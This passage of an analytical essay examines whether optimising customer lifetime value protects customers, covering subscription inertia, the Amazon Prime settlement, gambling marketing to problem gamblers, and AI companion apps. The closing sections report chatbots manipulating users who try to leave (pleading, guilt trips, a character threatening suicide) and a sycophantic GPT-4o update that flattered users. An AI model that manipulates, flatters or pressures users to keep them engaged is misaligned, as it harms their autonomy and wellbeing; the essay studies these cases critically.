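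Companies have traditionally chosen which customers to target with retention offers by predicting who is most at risk of leaving. Eva Ascarza questioned this in a 2018 paper, "Retention Futility", which the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for Retention Futility* (2023) summarises. Ascarza ran field experiments with a North American membership organisation, which added a gift to its renewal letters, and a Middle Eastern mobile phone company, which texted customers an offer of extra credit. In each experiment, a pilot measured the offer's effect on randomly chosen customers, and a model then predicted which of the remaining customers would respond to it. Targeting those customers instead of the ones at highest risk lowered churn by between 4.1 and 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the customers at highest risk made more of them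 leave.

Some invented figures illustrate the difference between the two methods.

| Customer | Chance of leaving if left alone | Chance of leaving after a call | Effect of the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has already chosen a competitor | 60% | 60% | None |
| Is comparing prices | 25% | 10% | 15 points lower |
| Is happy with the service | 3% | 3% | None |
| Has forgotten the subscription | 5% | 30% | 25 points higher |

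A firm that targets customers by their risk of leaving wastes money calling people who will leave anyway. Uplift modelling targets customers by how they would respond to a call, so the firm calls those it could persuade to stay and avoids those a call would prompt to leave. This spares many people a pointless sales call, but it also picks out the customers who stay only because nobody has reminded them that they could leave. The firm can do this without knowing why they stay. Stochastic Solutions, an uplift modelling company, writes that often "the main thing preventing a dissatisfied customer from leaving is lethargy".

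Firms can also consider how much each customer is worth. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* proposes ranking customers by how much profit a retention offer would add after its cost, and reports two field experiments in which this made campaigns significantly more profitable. Under such a system, someone who would stay anyway gets no discount, whether they stay out of loyalty or inertia.

An experiment with a South American mobile phone company shows how honest advice can reduce lifetime value. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, studied 64,147 customers who regularly used more than their monthly plan covered and would have paid less on a larger plan in each of the previous three months. The company phoned 54,089 of them, chosen at random, to recommend switching, and offered those who agreed a $15 credit in each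 of the next three months. Managers hoped customers on a better plan would be more likely to stay.

Over the next three months, the company lost 10.0% of the customers it had tried to help, compared with 6.4% of the others. Only 828 people accepted the offer. They left slightly less often than customers who got no call, so a manager who looked only at them would have thought the campaign had worked.

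Ascarza and colleagues found evidence for two explanations. The first is that the call disrupted customers' inertia. Even those who turned down the offer were more likely than the comparison group to change plans later (8.2% versus 6.5%). The second is that the call drew attention to how much customers had been spending. The call raised churn most among customers whose use varied a lot from month to month or had been falling. A heading in *Why Retention Plans Don't Work*, a Knowledge at Wharton interview with Raghuram Iyengar, gives the commercial lesson as "Don't remind your customers that they have options".

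The researchers couldn't see where the customers went, so they don't know whether those who left found a better deal. Some may have left because they resented a sales call. But a system that learned from this experiment to maximise lifetime value would stop telling most of these customers about cheaper plans, whatever their reasons for leaving.

Contact doesn't always backfire. In another randomised experiment, *Target the Ego or Target the Group*, calling likely leavers raised their lifetime value by 2.1%, and by 6.4% when the firm also put their friends on the list to be called. A firm that measures these effects can learn whom to call and whom to leave alone, but in both cases it is measuring the call's value to the firm.

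### How long a lifetime is

The word "lifetime" often describes a much shorter period than it suggests.

| System | What it counts | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cowan and colleagues' bank model | Revenue minus costs | 5 years, checked against real outcomes for at most 2 |
| Wang and colleagues' model | Spending after the first purchase | 1 to 3 years in practice |
| Kuaishou's live system | Time until each return | About 20 sessions |

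*Predicting customer lifetime value* (Pollak, 2021) used five years of records from about two million customers of Clearly, a Canadian online retailer, to predict purchases over only the next six months. That is a shorter horizon than the bank's or Wang and colleagues'. The main obstacle to predicting further ahead is data. To train a model that predicts five years of spending, a firm needs customers it has already followed for five years, and by then its products and prices may have changed. The bank had only three years of records.

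A Kuaishou user who opens the app three times a day completes 20 sessions in about a week. Kuaishou's horizon is therefore long by the standards of recommender systems, but far too short to capture the effects of years of heavy use.

Short horizons weaken the arguments on both sides. For the subscriber worth 168, a twelve-month model captures only 52% of the value, so it understates both what the firm loses by driving a satisfied customer away and what it gains from a forgotten subscription or a slowly acquired habit. If harm such as debt or exhaustion takes three years to appear, a one-year model will miss it and record only a profitable customer.

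### How closely retention follows satisfaction

The best defence of customer lifetime value (CLV) is that it doesn't need to measure satisfaction, because satisfied customers stay. *Customer Metrics and Their Impact on Financial Performance* (Gupta and Zeithaml, 2006) sets out the usual reasoning that a firm's actions affect what customers think, which affects what they do, which affects profit. *Economic Recommender Systems* (De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach, 2023), a review of 135 papers on recommenders that take account of prices and profits, warns that manipulative recommendations can destroy trust and drive customers away, which would lower CLV.

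Customer lifetime value surely reflects benefit to the customer to some extent. In Facebook's year-long notification test, use and satisfaction rose together, and few people keep buying from a restaurant that makes them ill. But Gupta and Zeithaml also report that, during the 1990s, companies began to doubt whether satisfaction predicted behaviour strongly enough to rely on it. They add that repeat buying can be "spurious" loyalty, which comes from convenience or switching costs.

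One estimate suggests the link can be weak. Ascarza and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Wieringa and Verhoef in which 71% of the customers analysed were "inertial nonswitchers", whose decision to stay didn't depend on how attractive the alternatives were, how much they used the service or what kind of contract they had. The share will differ between industries, and some of these customers may have been content.

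Suppose, though, that 71% of a firm's customers would stay whatever it did, and that better service would raise the monthly retention of the rest from 0.90 to 0.95. With the same margin and discount rate as before, each of those remaining customers becomes worth about 77 more to the firm, but the average gain across all customers is 22. If the improvement costs 30 per customer, a firm that maximises CLV won't make it, even if every customer would have paid 50 for it.

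Satisfaction would still predict retention in this firm's data, because the responsive customers would stay longer when they were happier. A manager could truthfully report that satisfied customers are worth more. But the most valuable customers might not be satisfied, and satisfying the other 71% might not be worth the money.

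## Whether harmed customers leave: subscriptions and gambling

Repeat dealing protects customers only if they notice when a firm harms them and then leave. Subscriptions and gambling test this, because firms in both businesses have long tried to maximise what each customer is worth over time. People who pay for a subscription they don't want often haven't noticed that they are paying. Problem gamblers usually know that they are losing, but many find it very hard to stop.

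### When the card expires

When a bank card expires or is stolen, subscription payments stop, and the subscriber usually has to enter new card details to keep the service. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used card replacement as a natural experiment, because cards are replaced for reasons unrelated to the service.

The study used 2017 to 2021 records from a large American payment card network. It covered ten services with monthly billing and at least 500,000 subscribers each in the data. An agreement with the network prevents the study from naming the services, which include entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers. The study followed about 635,000 subscriptions for two years each, all held by people who got a new card 6, 12 or 18 months after signing up.

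A service lost about 2% of its original subscribers in an ordinary month, and about 8% in each of the two months around a card replacement. The real jump is sharper, because the researchers couldn't tell in which of the two months the new card arrived. Subscribers' grocery and petrol purchases soon returned to normal, so they hadn't simply moved their spending to another card. Einav and colleagues also cite a Danish competition authority study in which subscribers whose payments failed were 70% more likely to cancel.

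Some of the people who lapsed may have liked the service but never got round to entering their new card number. To allow for this, Einav and colleagues estimated two models. In the first, people can forget the subscription. Each month they think about it with probability λ, and when they do, they cancel if it is no longer worth the price. In the second, they always pay attention, but cancelling takes effort and so does renewing with a new card. Both models fit the data well, and the researchers can't tell from the data which is right. They suspect that forgetting matters more, but call their evidence circumstantial.

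The average λ was 0.18. At that rate, someone who has stopped wanting a service makes between four and five more payments before noticing. For the service that people thought about least, λ was 0.045, which means about 21 more payments.

Einav and colleagues then simulated ten years of subscriptions, once with subscribers as forgetful as the estimates implied and once with subscribers who checked every month. The table shows the results for four of the ten services.

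| Service | Chance of paying attention in a month | Average months subscribed | Average months if always attentive | Revenue relative to full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 50% | 23.8 | 20.4 | 1.14 times |
| C | 27% | 21.8 | 13.7 | 1.51 times |
| J | 29% | 9.9 | 4.2 | 2.25 times |
| B | 18% | 14.2 | 3.9 | 3.30 times |

Service B's subscribers barely thought it worth the price when they joined, so most would soon have left if they had been paying attention. Across all ten services, inertia raised revenue by 87% on average in the forgetting model and by 120% in the effort model.

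These figures probably overstate what the firms would lose if inertia disappeared, because they assume that prices would stay the same and that the same people would sign up. In *Discussion*, a set of slides about the study, Strulov-Shlain accepts that much of the sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers, and adds that how bad this is depends on why they don't cancel.

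About 1.4% of the cardholders had at some point used their card for a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow that economists treat as a sign of low financial sophistication. These people were less attentive, and their ratio of revenue with inertia to revenue without it was 75% larger on average. Three of the services raised some prices by a dollar or two during the study, which had a negligible effect on cancellations. Many subscribers may have thought the service was still worth the price, but a system trained on this data would predict that small price rises drive away almost no customers.

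Gym members can regularly see that they are wasting money, since they know when they haven't been. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied members of three American health clubs. Members who paid a monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. Those who eventually cancelled did so more than two months after their last visit. DellaVigna and Malmendier think this happens mainly because people overestimate how often they will go and how promptly they will cancel. Members who blame their own laziness for the wasted money have little reason to punish the gym.

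### Amazon Prime

Amazon had more to lose from angry subscribers than most firms do. Members of Prime, its delivery and video subscription, spend more and shop more often than other customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*. If the repeat-dealing argument is right, Amazon should have been especially careful not to trap them. In June 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon, alleging that it had trapped members in their subscriptions.

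The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people in Prime without their consent and knowingly made it hard to cancel. Its complaint described a cancellation process, which Amazon's staff called Iliad, with four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. According to the complaint, managers slowed or rejected simpler designs because these would have hurt profits. The FTC also quoted employees who described unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer". Business Insider, which obtained internal documents, reported in 2022 that cancellations fell by 14% at one point in 2017 after Amazon introduced the process.

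Amazon simplified the process in April 2023, shortly before the FTC sued. The company settled in September 2025, on the second day of a jury trial. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) writes that the trial was expected to last thirty days. The FTC (2025) announced a civil penalty of $1 billion and refunds of $1.5 billion. Neither Amazon nor the two executives who settled alongside it admitted guilt, Axios reported in *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025).

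The settlement lasts ten years. Amazon must show a clear button for declining Prime at checkout and explain the costs before it charges anyone, according to International Business Times' *Amazon Hit With Largest-Ever FTC Civil Penalty in Prime Case*. It must also let people cancel easily by the same method they used to sign up, and an independent monitor will check compliance. California Insider's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims* reports Amazon's statement that these terms largely match what it has done for several years.

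About 35 million customers were due refunds, according to Consumers' Checkbook's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion in Historic FTC Settlement*. The average refund was $43, or just under three months of Prime at $14.99 a month. Amazon's subscription revenue was more than $12 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to California Insider, so the whole $2.5 billion settlement equaled less than three weeks of that revenue.

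These figures show no clear brand damage. Subscription revenue in that quarter was 12% higher than a year earlier, although the lawsuit had been public for two years. It might have grown faster without the lawsuit, and many members value Prime and had no complaint about Amazon. The settlement also came more than six years after June 2019, the earliest sign-up date covered by automatic refunds, so a model with a five-year horizon at that date would have missed the penalty.

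### What a longer horizon does to a subscription trap

Tricking people into a subscription is most attractive to a firm that counts only sign-ups, because a tricked customer counts as much as a willing one. A longer horizon makes the trick less valuable if the victim sees the first bill, cancels and complains. It also discourages large surprise charges and poor service to customers who would notice them. But if the victim doesn't look at the bill, each further month makes the trick more profitable.

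A longer horizon also rewards a firm for keeping people from noticing that they are still paying, as with the forgetful subscriber who got no reminders. It likewise rewards obstacles like Amazon's and billing people without asking whether they want to continue. Some merchants can update a customer's card details automatically. This spares satisfied customers some trouble, but it also keeps charging many forgetful ones who would have stopped paying if asked for their new details.

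Some people avoid unwanted renewals by never subscribing. Einav and colleagues describe a field experiment at a European newspaper in which Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain varied whether a subscription renewed or ended automatically. Fewer people subscribed when it renewed automatically, which suggests that potential subscribers partly foresaw their own inertia. This is good evidence that firms lose some customers by exploiting inertia. But a firm can't detect this loss from retention data, which cover only people who subscribed, and a longer horizon doesn't add the people who were put off.

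### Why competition may not help

A rival that advertises an honest service can fail to win over subscribers whom another firm has trapped. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explained why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006).

Suppose a year's subscription costs 100 to provide. Half the customers forget to cancel at the end of the year and pay another 60 for nothing. These extra payments average 30 per customer, so competition drives the price of the first year down to 70. Careful customers pay 70 in total, and forgetful ones pay 130.

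Suppose an honest rival now offers the same service for 100, with no automatic renewal, and advertises what the other firms are doing. Careful customers stay with those firms because they already pay only 70. Forgetful customers who see the adverts learn to cancel in time, so they too buy from the other firms for 70, even though the honest firm paid to inform them.

This works only if cancelling is easy enough. If careful customers valued the effort of cancelling at more than 30, they would prefer the honest service. Competition therefore limits how hard a firm can make it for careful customers to leave, but not how much it earns from the others.

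The trap also depends on firms looking ahead. A firm that counted only the first year would lose 30 on every customer at a price of 70. Firms that count lifetime value can afford that price, so they compete with cheap introductory deals instead of treating existing customers better.

Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi reached a similar conclusion about loans in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (2010). In their model, lenders offer attractive terms to people who repay on schedule and charge a large penalty for delaying even a small part of the repayment. Borrowers who slightly overestimate their self-control sign up expecting to pay on time, then delay and pay the penalty. A rival can't attract them with a smaller penalty because they don't expect to pay one. Even a small misjudgment can leave these borrowers much worse off, although competition keeps the lenders'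 profits at zero.

Both models depend on people failing to foresee what they will do, but the newspaper experiment suggests that some people do foresee it. Other companies can also provide a remedy, and Einav and colleagues mention some that find and cancel people's unwanted subscriptions. These companies avoid the honest rival's problem because they charge for the reminder itself, though they usually sell it as another subscription.

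### Where gambling revenue comes from

A gambler who loses £500 knows it immediately. If noticing harm were enough to make people leave, gambling companies would earn little from the people they harm most.

A House of Lords committee reported the opposite in *Gambling Harm* (2020). It estimated that 60% of the industry's profits come from the 5% of customers who are problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so. On these figures, a customer in this group brings in, on average, about 28 times as much profit as one outside it. The estimate is rough because the at-risk group includes many people with fairly mild problems, and gamblers are bad at recalling what they have lost.

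Betting account records don't depend on gamblers' memories. *Patterns of Play*, a later study using data that the National Centre for Social Research and the University of Liverpool obtained from online operators, found that about 86% of betting revenue came from the 5% of accounts that lost the most. Some of these accounts belong to people who can afford the losses, so the figure measures how concentrated losses are, not how much revenue comes from harmed customers.

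Many operators ran VIP schemes, which gave the customers who lost the most free bets, cash bonuses, tickets to sports events and a personal account manager. According to figures collected by the Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, VIPs at one operator were 2% of customers and made 83% of deposits.

In 2020, the Commission told operators to check that customers could afford their gambling and to look for signs of harm before making them VIPs. It also required a senior executive to take responsibility for each VIP scheme. Under pressure from the Commission, operators had already cut the number of VIPs by 70% when it announced the rules. The cut doesn't show that the former VIPs lost less money, because an operator can identify its most valuable customers and send them offers without a VIP scheme.

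### The Sky Betting case

One such customer, whom the courts call RTM to protect his identity, sued Sky Betting and Gaming, a British online operator. He activated his account in April 2017 and began receiving direct marketing that July, according to the Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026). From then until the end of 2018, the company sent him at least 1,389 marketing emails, more than two and a half a day. The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025) reported that he often deposited money as a direct result and lost £46,000.

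Sky Betting held about 500 continuously updated measures of each customer's behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court*. Its marketing team used models to predict how customers would respond to campaigns, and used the actual responses to inform later ones. The models classed RTM as a "high-value" customer. When he stopped gambling with the company, it wanted to win him back.

A separate system was supposed to stop marketing to customers at high risk of harm, but it never classed RTM as one. The High Court judge found that its financial triggers were set too high for RTM to reach, even when he was spending everything he could get. In a hypothetical case, a trigger at losses of £5,000 a month would never protect someone who earns £2,000 a month and loses all of it. Those losses might well make him one of the company's better customers. Sky Betting's own witnesses accepted that some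 of its most attractive high-value customers might also be among those most at risk.

A model that ranks customers by expected losses will favour people who can't stop gambling, whether or not its designers intend this. In a separate investigation of Sky Betting's advertising cookies, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, found no evidence that the company had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers. Christl (2022) reports in *Digital Profiling in the Online Gambling Industry*, which a campaign group commissioned, that gambling companies' data profiles include signs of vulnerability and addiction. An operator could use such signs to protect these people or to target them.

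RTM argued that Sky Betting had used his data unlawfully and that this made him gamble more. In January 2025, the High Court ruled in his favour. Mrs Justice Collins Rice accepted that he had clicked the company's consent buttons, but held that his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely. His consent therefore fell short of what data protection law requires.

The Court of Appeal reversed this decision in April 2026 on all five of the company's grounds. It held that the test for consent is objective, so a court should look at what the customer did, what the company told customers and how the two related. The customer's vulnerability doesn't matter to consent, even if the company knew about it. The judges thought such knowledge might matter to whether the company had used the data fairly. They sent the case back to the High Court, where several of RTM's other complaints remain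 undecided.

RTM is appealing again, and the UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) dates his partial permission to 28 September 2026. One issue he has raised is whether consent has a subjective element after all.

The Court of Appeal also found no evidence that Sky Betting had used cookies for the direct marketing RTM complained about, although early coverage had said the company used them to track him across the internet. Sky Betting had built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions. Ordinary models of customer lifetime value use the same kind of data, so a gambling company would still have most of what it needs to find high-value customers if tracking cookies were banned.

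### When a gambler's departure is temporary

The harm eventually ended RTM's relationship with Sky Betting, but only after he had lost £46,000. Sky Betting suspended his account for safer-gambling reasons in late 2018 or early 2019, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1428*, and by early 2019 he had overcome his problem.

Gamblers who stop also often start again, so a firm has less to lose when exploited customers leave. In the repeat-dealing example, where one exploited customer in five leaves, restraint is more profitable once the firm's effective horizon reaches 16 periods. If marketing almost immediately brings back half of those who leave, the required horizon rises to 31. A company that counts only this week's bets from its current customers has little reason to send win-back offers, but they can be very profitable if it counts the next two years.

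Some gamblers try to leave for good by self-excluding, which means asking an operator to refuse their bets. In November 2021, Sky Betting sent an offer of 100 free spins to 41,395 people who had done this, and to another 249,159 who had unsubscribed from its emails. The Gambling Commission fined the company £1.17 million (*£1.17m fine for marketing to vulnerable consumers*, 2022). The company had already paid £1 million in 2018 for contacting self-excluded customers, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO probes Sky Bet as odds lower on sector data abuse*. Intended or not, these messages undermine the form of departure the repeat-dealing argument could most rely on.

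A longer horizon should discourage some of the industry's other abuses. An operator that refuses to pay out winnings, or hides unfair conditions in a bonus offer, makes a quick gain but may lose a customer who would have bet for years. Gamblers notice these abuses and can easily switch to a competitor. However, a longer horizon rewards timing free bets to an individual's habits, giving heavy losers personal attention, and setting the triggers for safety measures too high to affect them.

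Operators that plan for the long term could also profit from protecting their customers, because someone with a sensible limit may play for decades instead of losing everything in six months. Michael Auer and colleagues found some support for this in a study of customers of Unibet, another online operator. Those who set spending limits were more likely to still be gambling there a year later. But they had chosen to set the limits, so they may have been steadier customers to begin with.

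Whether limits are profitable for a gambling operator depends on how long moderate gamblers stay. Suppose a customer can either lose £1,000 a month for six months and then stop, or accept a limit and lose £50 a month for as long as they remain. At a monthly discount rate of 1%, the first case is worth about £5,850 to the operator. The second is worth about £840 with 95% monthly retention, and only about £2,500 even with 99%, which few services achieve.

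At 99% retention, the limit would be more profitable only if the customer lost about £116 a month or the operator expected the rapid losses to cost it more than £3,300 in fines and compensation. Sky Betting's £1.17 million fine came to about £28 for each self-excluded person who received the offer, far less than £3,300, although that fine was for a single email rather than six months of losses.

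## What chatbots, companions and business agents have done

A companion chatbot is already talking to its user when the user decides to leave, so it can respond immediately, whereas a gambling company has to email a lapsed customer. Researchers have studied closely how companion apps respond at that moment. Evidence about longer periods comes from month-long trials, a flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had to withdraw, and AI agents told to make as much money as they could in a simulated year.

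### Replies to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues searched the logs of three chatbots and found that users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations. The share rose with conversation length and exceeded half for some of the longest conversations. The most engaged users therefore give a chatbot the most chances to keep them from leaving.

The researchers then audited six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app's chatbot and then said it was leaving. Two people classified the replies to 200 of these goodbyes per app. They found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in the replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

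The five apps other than Flourish averaged 37% in the latest version of the paper and 43% in an earlier version. The most common tactic was to complain that the user was leaving too soon. About one in eight manipulative replies used the language of physical restraint. The manipulative replies all came after only four exchanges.

De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the apps' training, their developers' instructions or something else produced these replies. Some of the apps host characters that users create, and a clingy character may imitate clingy characters in fiction.

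Chai's result also complicates the obvious explanation, because Chai has openly trained its chatbots for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The company trained a second model on records of users' behaviour to score how engaging a reply is. The chatbot then wrote several replies and sent the one with the highest score. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%.

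Using a score for single replies therefore also brought people back on later days, so a firm would have made the same choice whether it looked at the current chat or at visits the following week. But Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that produced any. The audit came two years later, and Chai may have changed its system in between. Engagement training may also have taught the chatbots to prolong conversations in ways that don't show up when users say goodbye. Either way, the audit doesn't support the idea that training for engagement leads specifically to guilt trips.

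### What the replies achieve

De Freitas and colleagues tested the replies in three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In one, the 15-minute chat ended with the plea, an ordinary farewell or one of four other replies. In another, different people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it and to criticise it to others. The table compares the results of these two experiments.

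| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to leave the app (0–100) | Intention to criticise it (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Has one more thing to say before the user goes | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| Complains that it's too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
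| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

The paper's headline finding is that manipulative farewells raise engagement by up to 14 times. This figure is for the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" reply. The multiple is large because people who got an ordinary farewell wrote hardly anything more. The absolute increase was about three messages and 82 seconds.

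The last two columns support the view that longer horizons protect users. Pleading and grabbing each add less than a minute of chat, and they make people much more inclined to leave and to warn others. A firm would use both tactics if it counted only the current chat, but might well drop them if it counted the next year.

But the reply that kept people longest didn't make them any more inclined to leave the app, even though readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. In a further experiment, this kind of reply worked by making people more curious about what the chatbot would say next, not by making them expect to enjoy the conversation more. It worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen.

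By a rough estimate, lengthening the horizon would probably eliminate the plea but keep the hook. Suppose someone chats for 20 minutes every evening, and the firm counts total minutes over the whole relationship. The plea adds 26 seconds to each chat, or about 2%, so it reduces the total if it shortens the relationship by more than about 2%. The hook adds about 7%, so it reduces the total only if it shortens the relationship by more than 6%.

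Defenders of longer horizons can fairly reply that nobody stays curious about "one more thing" on the hundredth night. Each participant in the experiments saw the hook only once, so the results don't show whether people tire of it. The experiments also measured intentions, and people who have read two lines about an invented company have nothing to lose by saying they would leave it.

Short-run measures have another weakness. In the first experiment, anger made people write more messages to tell the chatbot off, but it didn't make them stay longer. An app that counts messages would record those complaints as engagement. Other people stayed out of politeness. One of them, after the chatbot had "grabbed" them, offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

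### Relationships that last for months

Real companion relationships last much longer than these experiments. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories, most of them in a diary exercise. The relationships had lasted from a few months to two years, and ten were ongoing. Six of the 16 had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which their makers don't sell as romantic partners.

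The chatbots often presented themselves as needing care. One participant's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved him, whatever she had answered before. When another participant mentioned being tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. If a chatbot treats a user's recovery as a threat to the relationship, its interests plainly conflict with the user's, and a user who feels responsible for it may not notice.

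Some users have found it hard to leave companion apps. One man decided to give up Kindroid but went back because his companions seemed so lifelike. He also said that talking to a companion that shared his experience of autism helped his mental health and was worth the $40. A woman who had planned to delete Replika after an exam began to doubt her decision during the farewell conversation. She did leave, but when she logged in again several years later, the companion told her it had missed her.

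Coercion had the opposite effect on another participant. When she tried to end a relationship with a possessive character, it threatened to kill itself. She left anyway and is now afraid to try another AI relationship. The repeat-dealing argument predicts this reaction, which also hurts other firms in the market because she avoids their products too.

Chen and Hiniker call such designs "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns", meaning interfaces that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to look after a relationship. They infer this benefit from the firms' business model and the chatbots' behaviour, but did not see what the firms optimised. The possessive character came from a user, who had based it on a mentally ill character in a book, so its threat may have had nothing to do with retention. The study also can't be used to estimate how common any of this is, because it had only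 16 volunteers, several of whom had already posted publicly about their experiences. It does add evidence to the farewell experiments that the same tactics appear in long relationships, where people have more reason to give in to them.

Not every reply discouraged independence. When the woman who later deleted Replika said she wanted to go out and meet people, her companion agreed that she should, then told her that she would always have it in the meantime.

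### Flattery that brought people back

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, shows how manipulation can go undetected in a company's tests without anyone planning it. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it's safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

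OpenAI's staff used the name HH for the version of ChatGPT that won the A/B tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times in November 2025 that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. OpenAI released HH anyway because of its A/B test results. The company's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

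Users began complaining at once. When one jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began the rollback on 28 April, four days after the release started.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concluded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This is the case for longer horizons, from the firm with the most direct knowledge of what went wrong. Thumbs-up ratings do reward whatever pleases someone in the moment.

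However, the daily return rate already measured behaviour over a longer period than a thumbs-up, and HH did better on it too. If the four employees who described this to the Times are right, a retention measure helped to select a flattering model. OpenAI has said in its posts only that its A/B tests include patterns of use and that the results were positive. HH also differed from the other candidates in ways besides flattery, and people may have come back because it had a better memory or more recent information.

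Later events at OpenAI weaken one possible defense of longer horizons, which is that the tests were too short. The quick backlash suggests that flattery may grow tiresome after a few months, but the version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged, and it remained in use for months. GPT-5, which replaced it in August, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend, and in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. OpenAI then let users choose a friendlier personality.

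Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some might have fallen ill without ChatGPT, and the cases don't establish how much flattery contributed. But several returned every day for hours as they got worse, and a company measuring success by return rate would have counted each visit as a good result.

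Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of flattery apart from everything else that changed in GPT-4o. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, they found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They then had people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more critical one. People who got flattery became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace with the other person. They also trusted their model more and were more willing to use it again.

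This result is a problem for the repeat-dealing argument. Part of the harm falls on someone other than the customer, the friend who never gets an apology. The customer loses something too, but is unlikely to blame the chatbot while feeling sure of being right. Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to return rather than actual returns, so their finding is best read alongside OpenAI's A/B tests, which measured returns but couldn't isolate the effect of flattery.

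### Four weeks of conversation

In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people at first found the warm versions of the chatbot more engaging than the cold versions, but the warm versions lost that lead. Their ratings for how engaging they were fell by 0.17 points a session, while those of the cold versions rose by 0.19. People found both equally helpful throughout.

Wanting changed differently from liking. People's weekly ratings of how sad they felt when their conversations ended rose by about two points a week on a 100-point scale, and slightly faster with the warm versions. Their sense that the AI understood them declined over the same period, whereas in a healthy friendship one would expect the two to grow together.

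Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot, so some of it may have been ordinary regret at the end of a routine. Kirk and colleagues also tried to measure attachment through behavior. At the end of the study, they offered participants the chance to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% accepted. Their odds of accepting were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once, a month earlier. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two groups, so repeated use may not explain the whole difference.

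In their classification of individuals, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. This result is less alarming alongside the other groups. About twice as many people, 45%, came to both like and want the AI more, which is how people respond to most things they enjoy. Another 18% came to like and want it less, and 14% liked it more without wanting it more.

The level of warmth mattered as well as the length of exposure. Moderate warmth produced the highest engagement, the strongest attachment and the greatest interest in future AI companionship, while maximum warmth put people off. A firm that tuned warmth to maximise engagement would therefore tend to settle near the level that also creates the most attachment, even without aiming for it. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point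 scale. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway to the level with the largest effects.

People who discussed personal and emotional matters came to rely on the AI more than people who discussed politics, and the gap grew over the month. Yet their emotional health ended up very slightly worse than that of the politics group. It was about the same as that of people who had only one conversation, so they probably missed a benefit rather than being harmed outright. The researchers required everyone to chat every weekday, so the trial can show whether people wanted to come back but not whether they would have done so unprompted.

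OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial of similar length, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the humanlike voice mode made no difference, which surprised the researchers. Heavy use correlated with worse outcomes. This doesn't show which caused the other, but it does mean that a firm's most engaged users, whom a lifetime-value model would rank highest, include a disproportionate number who are doing badly.

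### Finding the few who are susceptible

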